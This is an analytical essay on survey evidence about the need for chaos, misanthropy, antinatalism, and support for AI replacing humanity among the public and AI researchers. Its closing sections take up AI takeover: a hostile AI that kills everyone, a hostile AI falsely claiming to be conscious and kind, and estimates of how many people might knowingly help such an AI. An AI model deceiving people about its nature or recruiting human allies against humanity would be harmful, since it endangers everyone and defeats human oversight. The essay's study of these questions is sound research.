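All seven statements express a wish for chaos, so people who tend to agree with everything will get high scores. Petersen and colleagues therefore added two statements in favour of order, one being that "we need to uphold order by doing what is right". Agreeing with these lowers a person's score. Scores on all nine statements were distributed very similarly to scores on the original seven, which the researchers found reassuring.

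But two statements out of nine are too few to correct the problem. Someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 7 on the original scale. On the longer one, that person gets seven points for each of the seven original statements and one point for each of the two new ones, for an average of (7 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ 9 = 5.7, which is still extremely high.

Bertrams and Krispenz also found that the new statements measured something other than need for chaos. In their sample, a low desire for order correlated only weakly with the two kinds of need for chaos (0.13 and 0.23), while those two correlated with each other at 0.63. People who dislike talk of law and order may have no wish to see anything destroyed. The researchers therefore recommend the seven-statement version in German, though they regard this conclusion as preliminary.

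Another part of the American research answers the objection better. Petersen and colleagues found that people with a higher need for chaos were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, including those in their own party. A one standard deviation increase in need for chaos was associated with an increase of about 10 percentage points on the scale of willingness to share. In one survey, the researchers reversed the statements about rumours, so that agreeing meant a participant would "never share" a story. People who agree with everything would then have appeared both keen on chaos and unwilling to share, but need for chaos was still associated with willingness to share.

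Reversing the statements doesn't rule out random clicking, which puts people near the middle of both scales. Since most sincere participants score near the bottom of the chaos scale, and many would not share a hostile rumour, a few random clickers are enough to create a positive link between the two. Some of the surveys had attention checks, which would have removed some random clickers. Participants were also asked only what they might share, not what they had shared.

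Other researchers have only partly confirmed the link between the need for chaos and sharing rumours. A 2023 study covered by PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* concluded that the roles of this need and of party loyalty were "perhaps more nuanced" than earlier work had suggested. Party loyalty and ideology did not reliably predict who would share conspiracy theories.

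The link between need for chaos and voting also seems to change with events. Arceneaux told Science News that high scores were not linked to voting for Trump in 2016 or 2020, but that preliminary results for 2024 show a link. In Young and Arceneaux's 2025 survey, taken while Elon Musk was advising the government on mass dismissals, people with high scores trusted Trump and Musk more than other people did. A person who agrees that institutions should burn may be thinking mostly of whichever institutions are in the news. In the same survey, scores were highest among people under 40, those with less education and those who paid least attention to politics. Bogus respondents often falsely claim to be young, so the age difference in particular needs checking.

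Need for chaos does not seem to be mainly a dislike of human beings. Bertrams and Krispenz found a correlation of 0.29 between the seven-statement scale and misanthropy, which accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in either one. The scale correlated more strongly, at 0.48, with believing that political violence can be justified, which accounts for 23 per cent.

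## Dislike of humanity and the view that people should not be born

Misanthropy, a negative judgement of human beings in general, seems a more natural reason to welcome extinction than a taste for chaos. How common it is depends on how researchers define it. According to *Virtuous Misanthropes*, philosophers who write about misanthropy tend to agree that it is the judgement that humanity is a failure, and that a person can hold this view without hating anyone. The philosopher Svoboda, who defends this kind of misanthropy, argues that humanity is morally bad. Survey researchers have mostly measured a milder attitude.

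### Three questions about trust

The best-known measure goes back to Morris Rosenberg, who published a five-question index of "faith in people" in 1956. The General Social Survey, a long-running probability survey of American adults, has used three questions from it since 1972. They ask whether

- "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people"
- most others "would try to take advantage of you if they got a chance" or would be fair
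- people mostly "try to be helpful" or are "just looking out for themselves".

*Factors Relating to Misanthropy in Contemporary American Society* (Smith, 1996) combines the three questions into one index. A favourable answer scores 1, "depends" scores 2, and an unfavourable answer scores 3, so totals run from 3 (all favourable) to 9 (all unfavourable). In the surveys up to 1994, 22.3 per cent of Americans scored 9 and 26.5 per cent scored 3.

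The next table shows what share of people gave the unfavourable answer to two of the questions. The percentages are based on the unweighted counts on the General Social Survey's *fair* and *helpful* pages and exclude people who didn't answer.

| Unfavourable answer | 1972 | 1994 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people would take advantage of you | 34% | 40% | 43% | 47% |
| People mostly look out for themselves | 47% | 47% | 45% | 45% |

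In 2022, for the first time, more people said others would take advantage of them than said others would be fair. But opinions about whether people are helpful were almost the same as in 1972. The 2022 figures may need small revisions, because the General Social Survey's *Release Notes for GSS 1972-2024 Release 3a* (2026) list corrections to the 2022 and 2024 data for all three questions.

Trust has fallen further, though its present level is uncertain. Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an analysis of the same survey, puts the share who trust most people at 46.6 per cent in 1972 and 24.8 per cent in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in One Another* gives 34 per cent both for the General Social Survey in 2018 and for Pew's own poll in 2023–24. Part of the latest drop may come from the General Social Survey's move from face-to-face interviews towards web questionnaires.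 Allowing the answer "depends" may also affect the result. Among respondents in 2024 whose version didn't allow it, 34 per cent trusted most people, according to unweighted counts on the General Social Survey's *trustnv* page. A Marquette University poll in November 2025 found 51 per cent, according to the Badger Institute.

Younger generations are the least trusting. Downey estimates in *Trust and Well-Being* that trust was about 30 percentage points lower among Americans born 60 years after the 1940s generation than among that generation, and that belief in other people's fairness and helpfulness fell by similar amounts. Within each generation, opinions changed much less from one survey to the next.

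Answers to such broad questions also depend on what comes before them. The share who said that people mostly look out for themselves was 37 per cent in 1975, 51 per cent in 1976 and 35 per cent in 1978. Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds about human nature twice in three years. Smith points out that the question followed items about despair and alienation in 1976, but items about television, newspapers and similar topics in the other two years. Whether extinction would be good is also a very broad question that few people have thought about, so the answers may be just as sensitive to its position in a survey.

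### Why distrust is far from wishing people gone

Smith later co-wrote a study of 30 countries that, according to Hazlitt's *Why People Hate*, defined misanthropy as "hatred, dislike, or distrust of humankind". The three questions cover only distrust.

Even distrust may be too strong a word for some of the answers. In a 1983 experiment that Smith reports, 57 per cent of people thought that most people can be trusted. When the question also offered "you can't be too careful", only 36.5 per cent chose trust. So about a fifth of the public seem to think both that most people are trustworthy and that caution is still wise.

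Smith also found higher scores among people who had been victims of crime, lost a job or divorced. Black Americans averaged 7.23 on the index and white Americans 5.65. Smith suggests that the gap partly reflects Black Americans' position as a minority, since "most people" in America are white, and a group that has suffered discrimination has good reason to be wary of the majority. The gap is not evidence that Black Americans have more sympathy for human extinction.

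Most distrustful people are still willing to help others. In a March 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 67 per cent of those who distrusted most people said they would bring in the mail or water the plants for a neighbour, compared with 82 per cent of those who trusted most people.

At least about 86 per cent of Americans who think others would take advantage of them don't say that human extinction would be good. Of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed, 6.65 per cent said that it would be good. Even if all of them were also among the 47 per cent who gave the distrustful answer, they would make up only 14 per cent of that group (6.65 ÷ 47). This calculation assumes that the two surveys describe roughly the same population.

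A ten-statement scale by Luke and Maio (2009), in *Oh the humanity! Humanity-esteem and its social importance*, comes closer to measuring dislike. One of the statements, quoted by Jarrett (2009) in *Do you love humanity?*, is "On the whole, I am satisfied with the evolution of humanity". There is also a single question, with nine possible answers, about how favourable a person feels towards human beings in general. Luke and Maio studied how regard for humanity relates to attitudes such as racism, and their scale has no cut-off below which a person counts as a misanthrope. A low score could also come from disappointment, since people who are dissatisfied with how humanity has turned out may badly want it to do better.

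### Harsher statements about humanity

Environmental surveys contain stronger criticism of human beings, but most of it concerns the number of people or their behavior. In March 2026, YouGov asked 1,106 adult US citizens about statements from Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb*. An advocacy group ran the American survey behind the Center for Biological Diversity's *Contraception and Consumption in the age of extinction*. In *Behind the designs*, 160 interior design students in Jordan answered a standard questionnaire on attitudes to nature. The strongest statement comes from Schönegger's *What's up with anti-natalists* (2021), a study of 194 Americans.

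| Source | Statement, in shortened form | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the designs | Humans are abusing the planet. | 86% |
| Center for Biological Diversity | Society has a duty to slow population growth if that would help prevent extinctions. | 69% |
| YouGov | Overpopulation is a serious problem in the world. | 62% |
| YouGov | Humanity will "breed itself into oblivion" unless births and deaths balance. | 41% |
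| YouGov | We need population control, by compulsion if voluntary methods fail. | 24% |
| Schönegger | Humans do so much harm that it is wrong to have children. | at least 24% |

Four of these six statements are clearly compatible with wanting humanity to survive, and the one about oblivion is a warning against extinction. Compulsory population control is harsh, but its supporters may want it because they think a smaller population would last longer.

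Schönegger's statement goes further, because if everyone acted on it there would soon be no people. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and Schönegger reports an average of 2.93 and a standard deviation of 1.44. These two numbers set a lower limit on how many people agreed. For an answer x, the quantity (x − 1)(x − 3)/8 is zero or negative if x is 1, 2 or 3, and no more than 1 if x is 4 or 5. Its average across the sample therefore can't exceed the share who chose 4 or 5. That average is

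(1.44² + 2.93² − 4 × 2.93 + 3) ÷ 8 = 0.24,

so at least 24 per cent agreed.

This figure is surprisingly high, and there is good reason to doubt it because Schönegger recruited the sample through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where careless answers are a known problem. When 99 of the participants retook the survey about two months later, the average fell to 2.44, and the same calculation gives a minimum of only 15 per cent. The average fell even though the COVID-19 pandemic had begun by then, and Schönegger had thought that widespread suffering might make people more sympathetic to antinatalism.

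Most of the evidence on how many people hold the bluntest views, such as that humans are a plague on the Earth or deserve to die out, is anecdotal. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement shows that some people hold views close to these, but not how many. Remarks on social media are even weaker evidence because many are jokes. People can also pass off serious remarks as jokes, as they do when talking about violently destroying humanity in a fictional scenario by Critch and Tsimerman.

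### Who agrees with antinatalism

Antinatalism is the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong or bad. It is different from not wanting children. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 43 per cent of Americans without children said they would have none in an ideal world, but someone who prefers a childless life can still be delighted when a friend becomes pregnant.

Schönegger tested whether antinatalist views correlate with the "dark triad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism (cynicism and a readiness to use others), psychopathy (low empathy and disregard for moral rules) and narcissism. He measured these as tendencies in ordinary people, not as clinical diagnoses. Participants filled in questionnaires on the three traits, depression and attitudes to risk, and then rated four antinatalist arguments or statements. He excluded 82 of the 276 participants because they couldn't say in their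 own words what an argument or statement was about.

The table shows the correlation between each trait and total agreement with antinatalism.

| Trait | Everyone, including those who failed the check | The 194 who passed | The 99 who passed again in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Psychopathy | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Narcissism | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

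Depression also correlated with antinatalism, at 0.54 among the 194 participants, while attitudes to risk did not. Schönegger suggests that people who think little of their own lives may extend that judgment to everyone's. The study can't show whether depression leads to antinatalism or the reverse, or whether both questionnaires partly measure the same gloomy view of life.

All three correlations with the dark traits shrink as the checks get stricter, most for narcissism. A tendency to agree with whatever one reads could produce this pattern. Schönegger's four statements all favour antinatalism, so people with this tendency would score high on it, and most likely on the traits too. But the tendency can't easily explain the result for Machiavellianism, which barely changed. The follow-up sample was also small, and people hit hard by the pandemic may have been less likely to return.

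*Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* describes a better measure, which researchers developed in four studies with 1,088 people. They began with 22 statements and kept the five that best measured a single attitude. All five present having children as wrong or harmful in general. The researchers dropped the statements about environmental damage, so a person who objects to having children only because humans harm nature could get a low score.

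Among 297 people recruited through Prolific, scores on the new antinatalism scale were almost unrelated to affective empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings. The correlation was −0.08, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. This counts against the idea that antinatalists are mostly callous, but it doesn't refute Schönegger's result, because low empathy is only one part of psychopathy. People with higher scores tended to be less socially conservative (a correlation of −0.43) and, to a lesser extent, less satisfied with life (−0.20).

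Neither study estimates how many people are antinatalists. The new scale was also given to 99 self-described antinatalists from Reddit, who scored 2.8 standard deviations higher on average than the Prolific sample. If scores in the Prolific sample followed a bell curve, about 3 people in 1,000 would score as high as the average Reddit antinatalist, and about 9 in 100 would score above the halfway point between the two groups. A bell curve is a poor guide to such extreme scores, and nobody has established where on the scale antinatalism begins. A population estimate could therefore be well under 1 per cent or close to 10 per cent, depending on the cut-off.

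### Why an antinatalist may oppose killing anyone

If nobody had children, humanity would die out, so a consistent antinatalist has to accept extinction, but not necessarily every way of bringing it about.

The best-known argument for antinatalism comes from the philosopher David Benatar. He argues that if a person never exists, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. He concludes that creating someone brings them harm, while not creating them avoids that harm and deprives nobody of anything.

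Under this argument, missing out on pleasure is bad only when someone exists to be deprived of it. Killing people who are already alive would deprive them of whatever good their lives still held, so an antinatalist can believe that a life was not worth starting but is still worth continuing. Other antinatalists object to birth because nobody can consent to being born, which gives them an equally good reason to object to killing people who haven't consented to die.

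An antinatalist who judges actions only by their total consequences might conclude, as some negative utilitarians do, that destroying humanity is justified because it prevents future harm. Someone who thinks some ways of treating people are wrong whatever the benefits would reject that conclusion.

Schönegger also gave participants dilemmas about sacrificing someone for the greater good, for example by pushing a man in front of a trolley. Willingness to do so correlated with antinatalism at 0.40. People who tend to agree with any statement would again raise this figure, and sacrificing one person to save several is very different from killing everyone. Still, the result suggests that antinatalists in the general public may be less firmly opposed to killing than one would expect from the philosophical arguments for antinatalism.

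An antinatalist who wants humanity to end only voluntarily may not welcome extinction as surveys describe it. Coleman and colleagues asked about humanity dying out "in the next 100 years". If everyone stopped having children today, some of today's babies would probably still be alive in a century, so extinction by then would require at least a few people to die earlier than they otherwise would. An antinatalist who noticed this could sincerely answer "bad".

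### Testing whether misanthropes welcome extinction

No published study appears to have measured both misanthropy and approval of human extinction in the same people. The German-language research on Need for Chaos measured misanthropy, but its statement closest to extinction described a fantasy in which some people survive. Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a worse future judged extinction less bad, but people can be pessimistic about the future without disliking humanity.

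The link between disliking humanity and welcoming its extinction could be weak. Someone who despises humanity may still want it to survive, because of their children or because they hope it will improve. Extinction may also be welcome to people who are very fond of humanity, because it would end human suffering.

To study how distrust, dislike of humanity and antinatalism relate to views on extinction, researchers would need to measure each separately, since the relationships could differ. They should ask whether extinction would be good or bad, first in general, then if it happened voluntarily through falling births, and then if it were violent. A random half of respondents should get the extinction questions first, because reading a series of complaints about human nature beforehand could easily affect their answers.

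If 12 per cent of the most misanthropic quarter of people said that extinction would be good, and about 5 per cent of everyone else did, a survey of about 700 people would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Careless answers are a bigger problem, because they could produce almost the same result with no real link between misanthropy and welcoming extinction. Suppose that 12 per cent of respondents answer at random, so a third of them call extinction good, and that half of them land in the most misanthropic quarter, because middling answers look misanthropic when most sincere people think well of humanity. Suppose also that 3 per cent of careful respondents call extinction good, whatever they think of other people. About 10 per cent of the most misanthropic quarter would then appear to welcome extinction, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. To rule this out, researchers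 would need to repeat the extinction question and include as many statements that praise humanity as condemn it.

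## Approval of AI replacing humanity among the public and AI researchers

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Successionists care a great deal about what happens after human extinction, whereas someone who dislikes humanity, or thinks that nobody should be born, can welcome extinction whatever follows. A successionist may think it a tragedy if an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, because nothing better would take our place.

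Surveys about human extinction are an unreliable way to count successionists. Coleman and colleagues' question didn't mention successors, so some of the 7 per cent who said "good" may be successionists. Adding a separate estimate of successionists to that figure could count them twice.

*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) applies the word to anyone who foresees that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts this. Some of these people see AI systems as humanity's children, or believe humanity should give way because it has done so much harm. Critch also includes people who would use powerful machines to get rich or to help their own group win, even if humanity died out as a result. People in this last group could truthfully tell a pollster that extinction would be bad.

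Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" leaves out too many people. Many in the technology industry reject the idea of handing the world to AI, but still want our species to give way to "posthumans", meaning radically altered versions of themselves, such as minds uploaded to computers. The investor Peter Thiel's view is harder to classify. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts that when a New York Times columnist asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated for so long that the columnist remarked on it. Thiel eventually said yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Whether that would amount to human extinction depends on whether those people would still be human, which a survey question would have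 to specify.

### The case for a successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes him making this case to an audience in New York. He said consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He thinks it would be silly to insist on preserving our species as it is if AI could carry the flame much further and feel kinds of bliss that no human can imagine.

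Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. He said that nothing about humankind is sacred and that most species go extinct, and he thought it would be acceptable for humans to go extinct too if they really were holding the universe back. Landymore reports these comments in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, drawing on a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price.

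The argument relies on a principle many people already accept, that suffering and happiness matter whoever feels them. Someone who believes a pig's pain matters has to explain why an AI's happiness wouldn't. Google co-founder Larry Page made this point in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for siding with humans against digital minds.

One weakness is that the successor might feel nothing, in which case replacing humanity would fail by Faggella's own standard. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median estimates were a 1 per cent chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, a 25 per cent chance that they would by 2034, and a 70 per cent chance that they would by 2100.

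Even if AI systems were conscious and happy, humans would not have to disappear to make room for them, since, as Critch points out, AI can be developed without sacrificing humanity. Successionists therefore need a further claim, such as that keeping humans alive and in charge would hold the machines back so much that the loss outweighs eight billion lives. People who reject killing one person to make others happier will reject that claim too, however large the gain.

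Vox raises a different objection, that nothing is valuable except to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A successionist can reply that a conscious AI would also be someone. The disagreement is then about whether humans may favour their own kind, as parents favour their own children, when something else could have a better life.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes that he used to believe in AI replacing humanity and still finds the arguments for it compelling, though he now disagrees with them. He sees no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. That seems right, but greater ability doesn't by itself give anyone the right to replace others.

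### Polls on living under AI

In November 2026, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) presented a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. The firm asked just over 2,000 Americans, a sample meant to represent US adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success.

| Future | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% | 20% |
| A future run by AI | 67% | at most 33% |
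| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% | at most 41% |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% | at most 28% |

The upper limits count everyone who wasn't opposed, including people who weren't sure. On the question about work, 15 per cent weren't sure. If the same share were unsure about AI rule, 18 per cent would favour a future run by AI and 26 per cent would accept living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The true shares could be lower, because superintelligence is harder to picture than life without a job, so more people may have been unsure about it.

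Careless answers are a smaller problem here than for the finding that 7 per cent say extinction would be good. Even if a fifth of respondents chose at random among three answers, they would account for less than 7 percentage points of the share in favour.

The bigger problem is that approving of AI rule is very different from approving of replacement, because AI rule assumes that humans still exist. Those who favor it may hope it will bring humanity honest government and better hospitals.

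Opposing AI rule is also a milder position than opposing superintelligence altogether. In the same survey, 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Therefore, at least 14 per cent of respondents (59 − 45) rejected life under superintelligent AI but did not oppose its existence. Some of them may want a very capable AI that follows orders.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports that 17 per cent of Americans in early 2026 thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly beneficial to people, while 69 per cent thought it would be mostly harmful. The question was about benefits to people, so someone who wanted AI to replace humanity and expected people to die out could sincerely answer "harmful".

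In the same results, optimism varied greatly with the wording of the question. When the firm asked about the long-term impact of AI "on society as a whole", 18 per cent of Americans were optimistic and 39 per cent were pessimistic. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, 44 per cent were optimistic and 41 per cent were pessimistic. The first question offered "not sure" as an answer, which 29 per cent chose. Because the pessimistic share hardly differed, the extra optimists probably came largely from people who would otherwise have been unsure or neutral.

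Another poll seems to show much more support for AI rule. Beliefnet reports that in a Haskins Emerging Issues Center survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, 41 per cent supported giving an advanced AI system control over most public policy decisions, and 35 per cent would let one control the world's largest militaries.

The respondents' age and the question wording may each explain part of the difference from the Blue Rose survey. The question about militaries gave reducing deaths in war as the purpose, so a person could agree out of concern for human life. Careless answers could also matter more, because someone who clicks at random between support and opposition will express support half the time, and because bogus respondents often claim to be young.

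### How people weigh AI's interests against their own

A person who ranks the interests of AI above those of humans would have a reason to favour replacement. The closest survey measures of this view are questions about rights and protections for AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) analysed nationally representative American surveys from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38 per cent of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, but 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

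If the same people answered the questions about rights for sentient AI and a ban on it, at least 7 per cent must have supported both (38 + 69 − 100). Those answers are consistent, because people can want to protect a being that can suffer and also think that nobody should create it. Similarly, many people support laws against cruelty to animals without wanting animals to replace humanity.

The 38 per cent figure looks higher than the Blue Rose result, where at most 28 per cent could have supported legal rights for AI. Opposition to AI rights may have grown between 2023 and 2026, but Anthis and Ladak also specified that the AI was sentient. A respondent who thinks of today's chatbots as just software could oppose rights for them and still support rights for a machine that feels pain.

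Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and 825 American adults to imagine being confident that an AI system had subjective experience. Support for protecting such systems was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Respondents were divided on whether the systems' welfare deserves protection for its own sake.

Only 35 per cent of researchers thought that AI systems with subjective experience should have computing rights, such as access to energy and the freedom to develop themselves, compared with 49 per cent of the public. But only 17 per cent of researchers agreed that developers should never build such systems, compared with 41 per cent of the public. Someone could want to build a conscious machine and still expect to remain in charge of it, and none of these questions required respondents to choose between AI's interests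 and human survival.

### The closest thing to a direct question

No published poll appears to have asked directly whether it would be good for AI to replace humanity. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a German study, comes closest. The researchers showed 1,100 people short statements about what AI might do within ten years, including "destroys humanity", and asked whether each would be positive or negative. They converted the six possible answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

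| In 10 years, AI ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | −66.1 |
| decides about our death | −51.4 |
| decides on hiring, promotions, and terminations | −45.5 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −43.5 |
| destroys humanity | −43.4 |
| destroys many jobs | −33.5 |
| improves our health | +23.8 |

The German respondents rated the destruction of humanity about as bad as loneliness and clearly less bad than crime. They would be very unlikely to say so after a minute's thought. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements on several scales, and half finished the survey in under ten minutes. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures quick impressions. Respondents also thought the destruction of humanity unlikely within ten years, and some may have rated it mildly because they didn't take it seriously.

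The average doesn't show how many people approved. The six answers are worth −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100. An average of −43.4 would result if everyone chose −60 or −20, so that nobody approved. It would also result if 47 per cent chose +20 and the rest chose −100:

0.47 × 20 + 0.53 × (−100) ≈ −43.4.

Brauner and colleagues have posted their data, so anyone could count the positive ratings. About 230 people rated each statement (1,100 × 15 ÷ 71), which would make the count about as precise as either of the American surveys on extinction. But the scale had no neutral answer, so indifferent people had to choose a positive or negative rating, and anyone clicking at random would give a positive one half the time. The statement also describes destruction without a successor, which many successionists would oppose.

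*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the same Germans with 119 academic AI experts, most of whom also worked in Germany. The experts' average rating across all 71 statements was −4.0, and the public's was −19.7. Most of the statements are not about extinction, so this gap shows only that experts feel better about AI in general. Only about 25 experts would have rated any one statement. If 5 per cent of experts approved of AI destroying humanity, there would be roughly a one in four chance that a group of 25 would include none of them.

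A better question would describe a world in which AI systems have replaced humanity and no humans are alive, and ask whether that would be good, bad or neither. A random half of respondents could be told that the AI systems are conscious and happy, and the other half that they feel nothing. If many more people answered "good" to the first version, their approval would depend on what the AI systems feel. Similar shares would mean that respondents were reacting to the end of humanity or had not read the question carefully.

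### Surveys of AI researchers

The large surveys of AI researchers measure how likely they think extinction is, not whether they would find it acceptable. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the research group AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Half of the respondents put it at 5 per cent or more.

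AI Impacts has also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be for humanity. Even this question doesn't identify successionists, because someone who expects AI to replace humanity and thinks this will improve the universe should say that the effects on humanity will be bad.

One extra survey question could therefore add a lot of information. In a random sample the size of Dreksler and colleagues' (582 researchers), about 6 people would approve of replacement if the true share were 1 per cent, and about 58 if it were 10 per cent, so the survey could distinguish between the two despite sampling error. But if 3 per cent of respondents chose at random among three answers, about 1 per cent of the sample would approve by chance, so a very low figure would be hard to distinguish from noise. Researchers who approve might also hide their view because it could embarrass their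 employers and colleagues.

### What insiders report

No survey has asked AI researchers this question, so the evidence on their views consists of public statements, reporting and one rough estimate. Sutton and Faggella have openly defended the idea of AI replacing humanity. According to Landymore, Page once called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

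Other names on such lists are less certain. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software, and many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. But one joking sentence is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, since he argued against Page's view in 2015 and has said he founded Neuralink, his brain-chip company, to help humans merge with AI.

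People who follow the subject most closely mostly describe successionists as few. Price called them "cheerful apocalyptics" in his Wall Street Journal essay. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told him that "the number of people who hold that belief is small" but that they are in very influential positions. Shapiro describes the group as "growing, but still small."

Vox disputes that the view is fringe. In September 2025, one of its reporters attended an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, and the audience loudly applauded Faggella's talk. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived.

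The symposium shows that some people in leading AI companies hold the view, but not how common it is. Faggella organised the event around his own idea, so the guests were bound to be unusually sympathetic. He told one dissenting speaker that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. Not all the guests shared Faggella's view, though. Some wanted to improve the human species or merge it with machines, while others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind.

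Critch seems to have made the only first-hand numerical estimate. He thinks that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

People may tell a colleague things in private that they wouldn't tell a pollster. But Critch didn't choose his colleagues at random or ask them all the same question. He has worked on the dangers of AI for more than a decade, so people with strong views on human extinction have had more reason to raise them with him. Colleagues who say that humanity should die out are also easier to remember than those who never mention it. If the estimate rested on 300 conversations, 1 per cent would be 3 people and 10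 per cent would be 30, so a few misunderstood remarks could make a large difference at the lower end.

Critch's range includes 7 per cent, the share of Americans who say that extinction would be good. The two figures describe different attitudes, so the overlap doesn't show that AI developers resemble the public. But there is no numerical evidence that developers are more likely than other people to approve of extinction. Critch separately forecasts that 1 to 10 per cent of all humans will tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people.

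Interviewers can also mistake resignation for approval. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over humanity permanently, because he sees no other option once superintelligence exists. He is not a successionist, although he accepts that humans will lose control. He said this was "not my preferred outcome" and that he feared everyone's death far more.

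The number of people who approve of AI replacing humanity may be rising. Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people find it painful to think about rapid AI progress and its dangers, and that an ideology that presents replacement as something other than a catastrophe relieves this pain. Such ideas could then spread whether or not they are true. This explanation is plausible, especially for people whose work speeds up the progress that worries them, but no survey data supports the prediction.

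### A worthy successor and a hostile AI

Someone can approve of a worthy successor without approving of a hostile one. An AI that killed everyone for their resources and filled the Earth with machines that felt nothing would be a disaster by Faggella's standard. Sutton's approval also depended on whether humans were holding the universe back. A successionist who takes these conditions seriously has as much reason as anyone to stop an unworthy AI, and perhaps more, since it could destroy the future they hope for.

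In practice, successionists may struggle to tell the two apart. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, researchers and members of the public both gave a median estimate of only 60 per cent for the chance that we could tell if an AI system had subjective experience. A hostile AI could claim to be conscious, kind and wise, and people who think it wrong to restrain AI might be more likely than others to believe it.

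Some successionists also set a very low standard for an AI successor. The company researcher Vox met in New York was content for humans to disappear because the human spirit would in some sense live on in AI trained on human writing. Any large language model would meet that standard, however it treated people. The egoists Critch includes among successionists might accept any AI that served their own goals.

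People who hope to become posthuman have a more selfish reason to be careful. They want to live for centuries, upload their minds or merge with machines, and an AI that killed everyone would kill them before they could do any of it.

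## From an opinion to a number of possible allies

The United States has about 267 million adults. Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Support for authoritarianism and use of force*, multiply their survey percentages by that population. For example, the 4.4 per cent who firmly agreed that the government should use private militias to enforce its policies become 11.7 million people. The same method turns the 6.65 per cent of Americans who said that human extinction would be good into

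0.0665 × 266,978,268 = 17.75 million people.

At best, this figure estimates how many American adults would tick "good" if all of them took the survey. Even that estimate is shaky, because the 6.65 per cent comes from opt-in samples, while Wintemute and colleagues used a panel recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses. Sampling error alone gives a range of 12.5 to 25 million.

Coleman and colleagues report what people thought of an outcome, but not what they would be willing to do. Their results therefore don't estimate how many people might knowingly help a hostile AI out of sympathy for human extinction.

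### Five steps from an answer to an ally

A person who ticks "good" belongs to the pool of people who could affect the outcome only if five more things are true:

1. They mean the answer.
2. They accept a violent end in which they and their family die too.
3. They accept a hostile AI as the cause.
4. They would act on this by knowingly helping.
5. Their help could make a difference.

The pool is therefore 17.75 million multiplied by five shares, one for each step. Each has to be a share of the people left after the previous step, because the attitudes overlap. Suppose that, of the people who mean "good", 10 per cent accept a violent end and 10 per cent accept a hostile AI as the cause. Then 10 per cent accept both if these are the same people, but only 1 per cent do if the two attitudes are unrelated.

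Existing surveys only help estimate what share of the people who say human extinction would be "good" mean it, and the estimate is imprecise. Careless answers could account for anywhere from none to all of the "good" answers, depending on how many respondents clicked at random.

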